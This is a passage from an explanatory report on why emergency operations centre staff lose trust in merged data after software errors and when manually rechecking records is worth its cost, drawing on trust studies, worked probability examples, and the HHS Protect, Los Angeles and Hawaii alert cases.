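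The study was too small to rule out aversion immediately after the error. One statistical model estimated the immediate difference at 0.01 in the algorithm's favour, while another estimated it at 0.08 against, with a plausible range from about 0.33 against to 0.18 in favour. The later rise is also uncertain because it was significant at the 5% level only after the researchers adjusted for participants' initial expectations.

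The display may have helped too. Beside every forecast, participants saw the advisor's average error over the previous 34 periods, so they could recognise the bad forecast as an exception. Leffrang and colleagues acknowledge that this could have affected the results. Most maps that EOC staff use show no such record.

### Why one error weighs so much

A common explanation is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect. Prahl describes a schema, or mental template, in which people make mistakes and learn from them while machines do neither. An error therefore surprises people. Because they assume that a program cannot adjust, they see the error as a "red flag" that the program will repeat the mistake.

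In the larger airline study, participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to give the exact rank for 30 of the 50 states, when the true figure was six. They also greatly overestimated people, expecting 17 exact ranks from a human forecaster who would get about two. In the flood experiment, participants did not rate the algorithm as clearly more useful than the expert before they started. High expectations probably explain some of the disappointment, but not why people forgive a human more readily.

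People may also infer general incompetence from failure on an easy item. This is a sensible way to judge a colleague, because people tend to find the same tasks hard. Someone who cannot find the town hall on a map will probably not find an unmarked farm track. Similarly, in laboratory tasks where an aid helps people search for targets, they lose more trust in the aid when it misses an obvious target than when it misses a difficult one.

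Inferring from a failure at an easy task that harder tasks will also go wrong is less reliable for software than for people, because what is easy for a person may be hard for a program and the reverse. A program that cannot tell which of two Mill Roads a caller means may still match ten thousand sensor readings correctly. However, an absurd error shows that the system has no check for absurd results, and it may lack other checks too.

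People also remember errors more easily than successes. A wrong closure on the map leads to an angry call from a driver and a story for the next shift, while nothing memorable happens when the closure is correct and the bus arrives by the other road. Leffrang and colleagues point to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This habit can also increase trust in the software, because recent successes may push an old failure out of mind.

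*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes an experiment in which participants did 40 rounds of an image-recognition task with an automated aid and rated their trust after every round. A failure by the aid changed trust more than a success did. Trust fell further after a failure if the round ended badly, and slightly further if the participant had got the answer right without help. If the same holds in an emergency operations centre, officers will lose less trust in the map when they catch a wrong road closure before the buses leave than when the same error strands a bus, although both are equally good evidence about the software.

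In a laboratory task where an aid identified faults in a system, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found that the aid's failures affected trust, complacency and automation bias more strongly than its correct recommendations did. This effect can be useful if an officer had not been looking at the traffic camera at all, because seeing the map fail may prompt the officer to check the camera.

### False alarms and misses

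When the map shows a red line on a dry road (a false alarm), staff have reason to doubt its other red lines, whereas a flooded road with no red line (a miss) gives them reason to doubt the unmarked roads.

After several false alarms, an officer starts to doubt the red lines that mark closed roads and either checks each one or ignores them. False alarms are no reason to doubt the roads shown as open, since software that marks too many closures has probably missed fewer floods. After a missed flood, the officer still finds the red lines credible but worries that a road with no line may be under water, and starts watching the cameras and the message queue for floods that the map does not show. If the map covers 400 stretches of road and marks 40 as closed, an officer who doubts the red lines has 40 stretches to check, while one who doubts the open roads has 360.

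Doubts about one kind of information can spread to others. An officer who is tired of false closures may stop opening the map, and so lose its correct information about open roads as well. The Copenhagen dispatchers may have reacted in a more limited way. Most of their cardiac arrest alerts were false, and they kept relying on their own judgement of the call.

Staff notice fewer misses than false closures, but they usually learn of a miss because someone has driven into a closure that the data didn't show. Each miss they hear about is therefore likely to involve a bad outcome, so it reduces their trust more.

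The choice of threshold affects how many errors of each kind staff will see. Suppose 50 of 1,000 stretches of road are flooded, and the software has two settings:

| Setting | Floods marked | Floods missed | Dry roads marked closed | Share of red lines that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 48 | 2 | 60 | 56% |
| Strict | 40 | 10 | 10 | 20% |

The cautious setting prevents eight misses and adds 50 false closures. It is the better choice if a missed flood does more than about six times the harm of a false closure, which seems likely when buses are carrying nursing home residents. But more than half of its red lines are wrong, so staff who judge the software by the red lines they check will trust it less than they would on the strict setting. A manager who chooses the cautious setting should tell staff to expect many false closures, or they may reject the map for errors the manager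 chose to accept.

### Is the fall in trust irrational?

An officer who stops using the map after one error assumes that the error is strong evidence of a faulty system and that whatever replaces the map will be more accurate.

An error is evidence of how reliable a system is. In the larger airline study, participants who had watched the model expected it to get 15 states exactly right instead of 30. It actually got six right, so their lower estimate was more accurate.

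How strong the evidence is depends on what else the officer has checked. Suppose a fusion system is either sound, with 1% of its records wrong, or faulty, with 10% wrong. Before the storm, the chance that the system is faulty is 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. An officer picks one record at random, checks it and finds that it is wrong. This result is ten times likelier if the system is faulty, so Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by ten:

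1/9 × 10 = 10/9, a probability of about 53%.

Now suppose that the officer checks another 99 records and all of them are right. A correct record is slightly less likely from a faulty system (90%) than from a sound one (99%), so each multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.99, or 10/11:

10/9 × (10/11)⁹⁹ = about 0.00009, a probability of less than 0.01%.

The probability of a fault has fallen from better than even to less than one in ten thousand, with the same single error. In this example, it takes about 24 correct records to cancel one error. People are therefore right to give a failure much more weight than a success, and experiments in which failures move trust further do not show a bias by that result alone. It is a bias to give the successes no weight. Staff can easily do this because they rarely learn that the 99 correct records were correct, since nobody calls an EOC to confirm that a road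 shown as closed was closed.

Even the 53% is too high for most officers, because they noticed the record for being wrong rather than picking it at random. A sound system with 400 records on the map will have about four errors, so finding an error somewhere on the map is almno evidence that the system is faulty. The table shows how the probability of a fault depends on what the officer knows.

| What the officer knows | Probability that the system is faulty |
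|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% |
| At least one of the map's 400 records is wrong | 10.2% |
| One record checked at random, and it was wrong | 53% |
| 12 records checked, one wrong | 28% |
| 100 records checked, one wrong | Less than 0.01% |

An officer who has found a mistake should therefore ask how many other records they could judge. If the officer drove past 12 roads marked as flooded on the way to work and 11 of them were flooded, they have seen one error in 12 records.

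The calculation assumes that errors are independent, and in merged data they often are not. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, Dietvorst said that people who see an algorithm err assume it will keep making mistakes, "which is probably true to some degree". The hundred records may also have little to do with the error. If 95 of them were gauge readings and the mistake was in one of five social media locations, only the other four locations are good evidence about that layer:

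10/9 × (10/11)⁴ = 0.76, a probability of about 43%.

If someone replaced the place-name list an hour ago, the records checked before then are not evidence of whether the new list is accurate. The objection can therefore justify a sharp loss of trust after a single error, but only in records that could share its cause, as with the stale bed count described earlier.

The premise about the replacement is the weakest. An officer who puts the chance of a fault at 53% should still expect the map to be right about 94% of the time, because even the faulty version is right about nine records in ten. Memory of which roads tend to flood, which we assumed earlier to be right 80% of the time, would be a poor substitute. Calling a crew at the water's edge would be better, but only for that road. When a wrong decision could drown a busload of people, 94% may well be too low, and the officer should call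 the crew. That doesn't justify dropping the map for the other 399 records.

The participants in the 2015 studies went wrong mainly in comparing the model with the human. Those who had watched the model were, on the whole, about as confident in its predictions as in the human ones, yet most bet on the human. It seems they would use the model only if it was clearly better.

Preference may explain part of the fall in trust. Antoniou separates aversion based on beliefs about an algorithm's ability from a dislike of choosing algorithms. Such a dislike involves no factual mistake, and people betting their own money may act on it. But an EOC officer is deciding for other people, who would presumably prefer the more accurate source.

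More accurate software may not be enough to change this. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future* reports work by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti, who argue that people may refuse even the best possible algorithm in inherently uncertain fields such as investing and medicine. If they are right, staff may accept software that locates flooded roads sooner than software that forecasts the next flood, because only the first can be nearly perfect.

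### What restores trust

In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025) showed 68 people a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions. The third answer was wrong. After every answer, participants rated their trust in the model and the reliability of that answer. Each participant had one of three aids intended to repair trust: confidence scores, an explanation of what the system could do, or a way to give feedback and have some control.

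Trust dropped right after the error and then recovered logarithmically, quickly at first and then more slowly. Ratings of the answers' reliability recovered much faster, so participants could see that the model was right again but still held back their trust. Some expressed lasting distrust in their comments. The three aids did not differ in their effect. Because every participant had one of them, the experiment cannot show whether all of them helped or none did.

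Martell and colleagues warn that early errors may damage trust irrevocably, but the 17 answers that followed the error in a single session are limited evidence for that. Slow recovery can also be reasonable. With the sound and faulty systems described above, the probability of a fault would still be 15% after one error and 19 correct answers, compared with 10% at the start.

Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) had 208 people judge 14 legal cases before and after seeing advice from an AI, and trust fell significantly after both early and late errors. An EOC therefore cannot prevent a loss of trust just by making sure that the software performs well in its first week.

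Evidence that the software has improved may work better. In *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) report that people assume algorithms cannot learn from mistakes, and show in seven studies that aversion falls when people see that algorithms can. Participants in earlier work by Dietvorst and colleagues rated human forecasters above the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. In an EOC, the map could show a note that a technician corrected the place-name list at 19:40 and that 12 reports moved as a result. The note has to be true, though. Most rule-based software repeats a mistake until somebody changes the rule, and staff who expect it to learn unaided will trust it too much.

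People are also more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its output. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), found that the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference to this willingness. Participants who could make adjustments were more satisfied, more likely to believe that the algorithm was better than they were and more likely to choose it again. An officer who can move a misplaced flood on the map or mark a closure as doubtful may therefore keep using the map. But if a tiny adjustment encourages use as much as a large one, the benefit comes from feeling in control, and managers should not take the officer's satisfaction as a sign that the map has become more accurate.

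Good performance over time may be enough by itself to restore trust. In the flood experiment, nine good forecasts followed the bad one, and the algorithm gained influence relative to the expert. Leffrang and colleagues warn that this could go too far and lead people to use the algorithm blindly. The aim is calibrated trust, so restoring trust in faulty software would do harm.

Recovery also depends on whether people keep working with the software. In *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness*, Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues (2023) had 54 people play two rounds of a computer game, moving boxes with a virtual robot. For half of them, the robot failed during the second round. Those players trusted and liked the robot less and became less reliable partners to it. A common operating picture depends on similar cooperation, because staff have to enter reports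 and flag mistakes. If they stop after a bad error, the map will get worse and their distrust will become justified.

### When the public sees the mistake

There is little evidence yet on how the public reacts to mistaken disaster alerts from AI. Bittle (2026), in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, reports that after Hurricane Isaias in October 2026, a county emergency manager published an incorrect AI-generated graphic of where high winds might threaten the Alabama coast. The account came from an expert who had heard it from a meteorologist, and it does not cover how residents responded. Researchers have also designed an online experiment in which 420 people in a disaster-prone community would see a hurricane alert labelled as written by either an AI or a person. Some alerts would give a shelter address that local people could easily recognise as wrong. When the researchers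 presented the design in July 2025, they predicted that mistakes would damage trust in the AI more than trust in the person, but they reported no results. Even a clear result might not apply to EOC officers, because an officer may have used the same map all night and can weigh an error against its earlier performance, while a resident who sees one alert on a phone has no such record.

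## Why centres go back to checking by hand

An officer who no longer trusts the map still needs to know which roads are open before the buses leave. The obvious way to find out is to check the calls, messages and gauge readings that the software has merged. Officers who trust the map may also recheck it, because they would take the blame for a wrong order or because a rule requires it.

### What counts as re-verification

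Re-verification means checking software output by hand to decide whether to use it. Staff may go back to the original sources or get a fresh observation, for example by asking a crew to look at the road. The re-verification burden is the staff time this takes and the delay it causes. Similar work in an emergency operations centre does not always meet this definition.

| Activity | Example | How it relates to the software |
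|---|---|---|
| Re-verification | The map shows Mill Road closed, and an officer phones the highway crew before rerouting the buses | Repeats work the software has done |
| First-time source checking | A photograph arrives, and an officer asks the resident which Mill Road it shows before the software merges it | Comes before any merged output exists |
| Quality audit | After the storm, an analyst compares 100 random closures with the highway department's log | Measures how accurate the software is, without deciding whether to act on a record |
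| Manual work that was never automated | An officer phones a shelter every evening because it has no data feed | Covers work the software never did |

A phone call to a shelter is re-verification if the shelter's bed count is already on the map and the officer is calling to confirm it. If the shelter has no data feed, the officer would have to call even if the county had never bought the software. A centre that attributes both kinds of call to distrust of the merged data will overestimate how much work that distrust causes.

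Staff can recheck one doubtful record, everything from one feed, or the whole map. Rechecking the whole map, called blanket re-verification, leaves them with nearly all the work they would have without the software, plus the work of running it.

No published study appears to have recorded what EOC staff checked after an error in their merged data. The evidence comes from a field study of railway signallers, exercises in which emergency managers discussed hypothetical tools, and accounts of three public failures, only one of which involved merged data.

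### AI as an intern

*Emergency Operations Center of the Future Technology Exercises* (Betzsold, Otte and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises that the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory held in Nashua, Boulder and Seattle in spring 2025. Emergency managers, firefighters, police, utility staff and others chose cards showing what a technology could do and combined them into 13 imagined tools. They then discussed how each tool might help and what could go wrong. One tool would fuse data for planning, and another would produce a common operating picture.

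Participants in the study by Betzsold and colleagues liked the idea of AI as a "highly capable intern". They preferred this to "assistant" because an intern works under direction and a supervisor reviews the work before it has any effect. They reportedly held this view because they thought decisions that can lead to deaths and lost homes need an understanding of context that machines lack, not because they wanted to protect their jobs.

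Applying this advice literally to data fusion would mean rechecking every merged record. A supervisor can read an intern's draft plan in one sitting, but fusion software may update hundreds of records during a storm. The participants also expected the tools to save time, and thought the common operating picture would need fewer people to collect, analyse and share information. In at least one case they recognised the conflict between checking and saving time, warning that a risk-assessment tool would be less useful if verifying its output became "unwieldy". Their comparison leaves out that a supervisor would normally check a good intern's work less closely after a few months.

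The exercises are evidence of attitudes rather than behaviour, and officers responding to a flood may check far less than they think they should. The exercises covered mitigation, the long-term work of reducing damage from future disasters, and nobody used a live system. PNNL also recruited from its own network and from people who had already shown an interest in the project.

### Who takes the blame

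Participants in the exercises thought that fear of making a mistake and harming their community would make people hesitate to use a data fusion tool. They also worried about liability if a common operating picture later proved incomplete or inaccurate.

A false alert can have personal consequences for an agency's leaders. DW's *Top officials resign after false missile alert in Hawaii* (2018) reports that the top two officials at Hawaii's emergency management agency resigned after the agency's false missile alert in January 2018, although an employee had sent it.

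Officers are also more likely to be blamed for errors than for delays caused by checking. If an officer follows the map and a bus gets stuck in floodwater, an inquiry can identify the officer and the record. If the officer spends twenty minutes checking the route while another request waits, probably nobody will trace any harm to the checking. An officer who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to check more than is best for the public.

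This argument is plausible, but none of the evidence here measures how much accountability changes what staff check. Accountability could even lead officers to check less if they think that "the map showed it as open" will excuse them. In Skitka's flight experiment, students who felt that the automated aid had taken over responsibility made more errors.

### Understanding the software

When a merged record does not show its sources, checking it seems more necessary and takes longer. An officer who doubts a road closure due to flooding, for example, has to phone around to find out who reported it. If the record showed its sources, the officer could open it and read the message from the crew that reported the flood in a few seconds.

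Emergency managers say they want to see the sources. Participants in the PNNL exercises thought users of a common operating picture would need to know what data went into it and how those data affected the result. *To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a Virginia Tech case study based partly on workshops in the US, found that most practitioners were cautious about AI, partly because they cannot see how it reaches a decision.

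The best evidence on what people do at work comes from the railways. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) observed 21 experienced signallers in four UK control centres. The signallers' software sets each train's route, but they can overrule it by setting a different route first. For 90 minutes, an observer recorded each signaller's activity every five seconds.

Signallers spent between 1% and 19% of their time intervening, even though those observed at the same workstation had almost identical traffic. Those who intervened least had more trust in the software and were more likely to say they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions.

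The comparison involved only 13 people, eight who intervened little and five who intervened a lot. The two groups differed significantly on seven of the 19 questionnaire statements. Chance alone would produce about one such difference, so the result is probably not a fluke. It is less clear that understanding the software reduced the interventions, because signallers who intervene less may learn more about how it behaves. Those who intervened little were also more likely to agree that the software gives explicit information about what it is going to do, although it does not show which route it will set next. Some of the answers may therefore reflect a general liking for the software.

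Rechecking is also closer to monitoring than to intervening. Monitoring took up 48% of the signallers' time on average, and Balfe and colleagues found no difference in trust between those who monitored a lot and those who monitored little. That comparison included 14 people, so only a large difference would have been detectable. Still, the study is stronger evidence that people overrule software they do not understand than that they watch it more closely.

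The study of signallers gives little support to the idea that people go back to manual work because they are confident in their own skill. Most signallers thought they were more competent than the software, but their ratings of its competence did not distinguish those who intervened often from those who seldom did. The pathologists described earlier did rely less on AI when they were confident in their own estimates. The signallers may have been too similar for such an effect to appear, since all had at least five years' experience with the software. EOC staff vary more, from permanent officers to people on loan for the night.

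The signallers rarely gave up the software completely, and only one worked without it during an observation. All agreed that it performed well in normal running, but most thought it performed badly during disruption, when they had the most to do. EOC staff could reasonably think the same of a map that has worked well all year and is now being used in its first hurricane.

Staff may also return to older methods because they know them. In a later summary of the same PNNL research programme, Barr and colleagues write that people in emergencies tend to rely on familiar tools, and that trust and understanding keep them from reverting. Their source is a 2006 study of why agencies fail to learn from disasters, which predates all the AI tools in question. The claim is plausible, especially for software that staff open only a few times a year, but nobody seems to have tested it in an EOC.

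### Disputed hospital data in 2020

HHS Protect is the closest of the three cases to data fusion in an EOC, although the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran it rather than an EOC. HHS launched the system in April 2020 to combine COVID-19 data from more than 200 sources, including data on hospitals' beds and supplies. *HHS's Collection of Hospital Capacity Data* (2021), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), describes how HHS set up the system and who used it.

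In July 2020, HHS told hospitals to stop reporting this information through a system run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). HHS officials told GAO that the CDC's data were incomplete and that the agency could not add new questions quickly enough. NPR (2020) reported that hospitals had only a few days' notice. None of the hospital staff it interviewed described problems with the old system, which they had used for 15 years.

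Many of the faults began before software merged the data. Hospitals did not know whether to count nursery beds or what qualified as an intensive care bed, so the total could be misleading even when software added the figures correctly. Officials in one state told GAO that 80% of the questions they received from hospitals about capacity reporting concerned definitions.

Healthcare IT News' *CDC analysis raises questions about HHS COVID-19 patient data tracking system* describes an analysis, obtained by *Science*, in which HHS Protect differed from state figures by more than 20% in 30 states. Becker's Hospital Review reported that HHS Protect showed 71% of Wisconsin's hospital beds as full on 16 November 2020, while another federal system showed 91%. It is not clear from these gaps which figure was wrong, and two systems may both be right if they count different beds, so an official deciding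 where to send nurses would have to phone someone to find out.

One faulty feed also led people to doubt others. In October 2020, PBS reported that Missouri had been undercounting COVID-19 patients in hospital since 17 October because of trouble entering data into the HHS portal. The COVID Tracking Project, which compiled pandemic figures from across the country, identified anomalies in five other states that might have the same cause. In Kansas, the reported number of intensive care patients had dropped from 80 to one.

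This doubt was reasonable because the same fault in the portal could have affected all the states. But it came from outsiders who were looking for errors, so it does not show that staff who find one bad feed then distrust unrelated ones. There is no direct evidence that distrust spreads this way in a working centre.

Officials in Florida, Iowa and New Jersey told GAO that they relied on their own data instead of HHS Protect. These states already had their own systems and had never handed the work over, so they were not returning to older methods or re-verifying the data. One received an automatic update on hospital beds every ten minutes, so not all of them were working by hand. HHS officials said that at least five other states relied on HHS Protect.

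From October 2020, federal teams searched the merged data for hospitals that seemed short of staff, beds or protective equipment, then checked with the state before sending help. By June 2021, they had flagged about 2,600 shortages. States resolved about 1,500 of these, about 100 needed federal support, and the rest needed no action.

Only about 4% of the flags led to federal help, so phoning to check each one was much cheaper than sending a medical team every time. Many of the other flags marked real shortages that states could fix themselves. But the checks were sometimes too slow. Officials in one state said shortages had ended by the time HHS contacted them. Officials in another said the data left out supplies shared between hospitals in the same group, and so could show shortages that did not exist.

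These teams started checking because HHS had made it part of the procedure, not because an error had destroyed their trust. The procedure began with an apparent shortage, so no one would have called a hospital that the data wrongly showed as well supplied.

### The false evacuation alert in Los Angeles

At 3:56 p.m. on 9 January 2025, Los Angeles County sent an evacuation alert intended for people near the Kenneth Fire, but it went out across the whole county, which has nearly 10 million residents. The failure was in distributing the alert rather than merging data, but it happened in a working emergency operations centre during a disaster.

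Rep. Robert Garcia's office, in *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (2025), blames Genasys software that failed to upload the outline of the target area to the federal alert system and did not warn staff that the outline was missing. Genasys believes a network disruption was responsible. The county cancelled the alert in 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a correction 20 minutes later.

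Los Angeles County (2025) told Congress in a letter that the state's emergency office began sending the county's phone alerts with different software on 10 January. County staff chose the area for each alert, helped to write the message and confirmed the details before the state sent it. The county returned to Genasys on 30 January, after the company added safeguards and tested the system.

The county mostly replaced one alerting system with another rather than rechecking data. Its letter does not describe a return to its older method, in which staff drew target areas by hand and moved files between several systems. The county considers that method slow and prone to errors.

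One episode comes close to re-verification. In the days after the false alert, some phones kept receiving old messages, so the county checked both the Genasys software and an independent tracking system and confirmed that no alerts were active. This was a narrow check, prompted by a specific sign that something was wrong.

A second officer looking at the same screen would probably have approved the alert, because the county knows of no obvious sign on the screen that the message would go to everyone. The county's software now warns the user before an alert goes county-wide, which adds no work to ordinary alerts. But Genasys could not reproduce the error, so nobody can be sure that the warning would appear if the same fault returned.

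There is little independent evidence of how staff worked during those three weeks. McChrystal Group's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025) covers only the Eaton and Palisades fires. According to KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency*, the review left out the false alert, even though Garcia's report had suggested the reviewers might investigate its cause. Staff may have checked every target area twice before passing it to the state, or they may have worked much as before.

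### Hawaii's two-person rule

Hawaii's false missile alert is a useful comparison because a person made the main mistake. On 13 January 2018, the state's emergency management agency told the public that a ballistic missile was on its way. The Federal Communications Commission's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* records that the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction through the official alert systems.

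The employee who sent the false missile alert had mistaken a drill for a real attack. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error* quotes the FCC's finding that the employee's agency had not required a second officer to confirm a missile alert before it went out.

Fortune (2018) reported that the agency's head, Vern Miyagi, announced a two-person rule on the day of the alert. He was then describing the event as basically a mistaken mouse click. More than two weeks later, the regulator revealed that the employee had believed the attack was real. The rule still suited the real cause, because a second officer might have known about the drill. The state also suspended its drills and required extra approvals for tests, according to RallyPoint.

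Hawaii's rule requires a second officer to confirm a colleague's decision rather than software's output, so it is not re-verification. But it shows that an agency may add manual checks after a human error too. Los Angeles County responded to a software error with a software warning and a temporary change of system. Two cases cannot establish a pattern, but these do not suggest that agencies impose more manual checking after software errors than after human ones.

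The Hawaii false alert is an imperfect test, because software contributed to that error as well. NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert* quotes the state's report, which attributed the error to "insufficient management controls, poor computer software design, and human factors". Employees sent tests and real alerts from the same interface, using a drop-down menu.

Staff can be required to keep checking by hand long after they trust the system again. An officer who joins a centre years after an incident must follow its two-person rule even if the system has worked perfectly since. Better software will not reduce that work until a manager changes the rule. The extra step also delays genuine alerts, when even a short delay could matter a great deal.

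### Is checking everything an overreaction?

Suppose an officer finds one false closure on a map with 400 records and asks the night shift to recheck all of them. Most of the records may have nothing to do with the error, and the check may not find the fault. If five officers each read the same merged record, they will all approve it if the mistake is in a source that none of them opens. Rechecking also takes time, and as the federal teams found with hospital shortages, the answer may arrive after the problem has ended.

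Going back to manual methods can also introduce errors. Los Angeles County had replaced hand-drawn alert areas partly because staff made mistakes with them. The analysts in The Hague, who worked without automated fusion, knew that their infection records were incomplete and used them anyway.

The officer could reply that nobody has told the centre how often the map is wrong. If the vendor has published no error rate and the county has never measured one, a display with no visible errors is weak evidence that the other 399 records are right. When the cause of an error is unknown, staff cannot tell which other records it affected, so they have no obvious place to stop checking.

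Los Angeles County's decision to stop using Genasys was reasonable. The county had sent dozens of alerts without incident that month, but nobody could reproduce the fault, a repeat could have alarmed millions of people, and the state had another system ready. An EOC that loses trust in its fusion software often has only its own staff and their phones to fall back on.

Wide checking is easier to defend when somebody records the results and uses them to decide when to stop. After hospitals switched to HHS Protect in July 2020, the COVID Tracking Project compared the system's figures with those from the states and found contradictions. It kept comparing them, and by January 2021 it considered HHS Protect the most reliable federal source of pandemic data (*America's Most Reliable Pandemic Data Are Now at Risk*, The Atlantic, 2021). This outside audit took about six months, so an EOC could not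 copy it during a storm, but it shows how people can start with justified distrust of a source and come to trust it by checking.

An officer can do something similar on a smaller scale by checking a random sample. If 20 of the map's 400 records were wrong, a random check of 60 would miss all of them only about 4% of the time. Finding no errors would therefore be good evidence that fewer than one record in twenty is wrong. Checking the 60 most suspicious closures would not give the same evidence, because they are not a fair sample.

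Checking a sample is much less useful against a rare error that could do great harm. In January 2025, Los Angeles County could have reviewed a sample of its earlier alerts, found them all correct, and still sent the next one to the whole county by mistake. A safeguard against mistaken countywide alerts would probably protect people better than rechecking every alert, provided that it works when the original fault recurs.

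## What rechecking costs and when it is worth doing

An officer who doubts a road closure can phone the highway crew and may have an answer in three minutes. Most counties don't have the staff time to do this for every record on a busy map, so somebody has to decide which records to check.

### When a check pays for itself

A check is worth making when the loss it is likely to prevent exceeds its cost:

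p × d × L > c

Here p is the probability that the record is wrong, d is the chance that the check finds the error, L is the loss that finding it would avert, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose that 3% of records are wrong and that a check takes three minutes and finds 80% of errors. The loss must then exceed

3 / (0.03 × 0.8) = 125 staff-minutes.

Checking a closure takes more time than it saves on average if an error would only mean an officer spending half an hour rearranging bus routes, but it is worthwhile if the error would strand a bus in floodwater and occupy two rescue crews all evening. To use the rule, a centre has to judge whether the error would be worse than losing about two hours of one person's work, without having to put a price on a life. For most records, that judgement is easy.

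Missing an error does almost no harm if nobody will act on the record, for example when a road is wrongly listed as closed but no bus or ambulance would need it that night. It does more harm if the same fault affects other records, as when a feed swaps coordinates.

The burden of a check depends on what the officer would otherwise have done with the time. Spending three minutes on one matters little on a quiet morning but a lot when a request for a boat is waiting, so officers need a stronger reason to recheck during a disaster.

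The rule also assumes that checking never makes a record worse. Suppose the checker wrongly changes one correct record in 100, perhaps because the county has two Mill Roads and the crew on the phone means the other one. Checking 1,000 records would then fix 24 errors and create about 10 new ones. If both kinds of error do equal harm, the threshold rises from 125 staff-minutes to about 210.

### Four people and 400 records

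In a hypothetical hour at an EOC, the software merges 400 records, 12 of which are wrong. Each check takes three minutes and, to keep the example simple, always finds the error.

| Plan | People needed for the hour | Records checked | Errors found | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 20 | 400 | 12 | 0 |
| Check 80 at random | 4 | 80 | 2.4 on average | 9.6 |
| Check the 80 with the highest risk scores | 4 | 80 | 9 | 3 |

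The last row is based on the assumption that three quarters of the errors are among the 80 records with high risk scores. About 11% of those records are then wrong, and just under 1% of the other 320. At the earlier detection rate of 80%, checking a high-risk record saves staff time on average if a missed error would take up more than 33 staff-minutes. For the other records, the threshold is 400 staff-minutes.

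The chance of error alone is a poor way to rank records, though. Suppose a record of a closure beside an empty campsite has a 20% chance of being wrong, but an error would waste only 10 staff-minutes. Checking it saves 0.2 × 0.8 × 10 = 1.6 staff-minutes on average, less than the check takes. The record for the only road to a hospital may have just a 1% chance of being wrong, but if an error there would waste 2,000 staff-minutes, a check saves 16 on average, so the officer should check that record first. None of these plans would detect a flood that is missing from the records.

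Expecting to find nine errors in 80 checks is also optimistic if somebody tuned the risk score on errors they already knew about. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which examines AI tools in regulated firms, found that people had to review about 2.7 times as much output as estimates made with hindsight suggested. If the same ratio applied to the map, staff would have to check 216 records to find the nine errors, which would take four people two hours and 42 minutes.

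In the same tests, reviewers had to check all of the output from a tool that gave no sign of its confidence, because they had no basis for skipping anything. Requiring the tool to cite its sources and state its confidence cut the share of output that needed review to 49%, and errors stayed within the set limit in 17 of 20 configurations. For the 400 records, that would still mean almost ten people checking for the full hour. Having the tool verify its own work reduced the share only to 44%, took 2.3 times as long, and was the only approach to exceed the error limit.

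*Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) gives a more encouraging figure. A language model checked about 7,000 fields in 200 applications, and on average 76% of its checks needed no human review. However, that 76% includes both correct checks and obviously wrong ones, such as those with a misplaced digit. A reviewer can spot a misplaced digit at a glance but has to examine the plausible answers to know which are correct. The 76% is therefore another estimate made with hindsight, and staff could probably skip reviewing a much smaller share.

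### What waiting costs

While staff check, the decision waits. If it waits t minutes and each minute of waiting costs w, the rule becomes

p × d × L > c + t × w.

Suppose a riverside caravan park has to be empty by 21:00, when forecasters expect its last road out to flood. The buses need 90 minutes, so the evacuation order must go out by 19:30. It is now 19:10. The route has 12 stretches of road, each with a 3% chance of being wrongly shown as open. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one stretch is wrong is

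1 − 0.97¹² = about 31%.

The route is much less reliable than any one stretch of it, so it is worth checking. Four people can check all 12 stretches in nine minutes, and the order will still go out on time. If they recheck all 400 records first, they won't finish until ten past midnight, after the order is due.

In this example, waiting up to 20 minutes adds almost no risk, but with a few more minutes' delay the road could flood before residents get out. A real flood can arrive earlier than forecast, so even the early minutes carry some risk. Staff can avoid part of the delay by boarding residents while a colleague checks the route.

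Nobody seems to have measured how much rechecking merged data delays an evacuation. The closest figures come from the Chicago police, who spent years following up alerts from ShotSpotter, a network of microphones and software that detects and locates gunfire. A reviewer at the company listened to each suspected shot before passing it on to the police. Officers then had to search within 25 metres of the location for victims, evidence and witnesses.

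In *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, Topper and Ferrazares (2026) found that for emergency calls unrelated to gunfire, dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer, officers arrived 13% later, and the probability of an arrest fell by 9%. Twelve of the city's 22 police districts received the sensors, at different times in 2017 and 2018, so the researchers could compare changes in districts with and without them.

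In their 2024 draft, Topper and Ferrazares estimate that dispatch to the most urgent calls was delayed by about one minute, against an average dispatch time of five minutes, and officers' arrival by about two minutes, against an average arrival time of 13 minutes. The city sent officers to about 70 ShotSpotter alerts a day. Each investigation took roughly 20 minutes and involved more than three officers on average, for a total of 75 officer-hours a day.

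The delays were longer on days with fewer officers and at times of day with more alerts, which supports the explanation that the alerts used up officers' time. But about 45% of the arrival times were missing, and the results did not hold up consistently when the researchers left out the districts that never had sensors.

An officer sent to a possible shooting does more than verify the alert, so not all of the 75 hours were spent rechecking. But the people who waited longer had called about other emergencies, so a log of time spent on gunshot alerts would not show their delays. An EOC that counts only the minutes its staff spend checking will likewise miss the delay to requests waiting in the queue.

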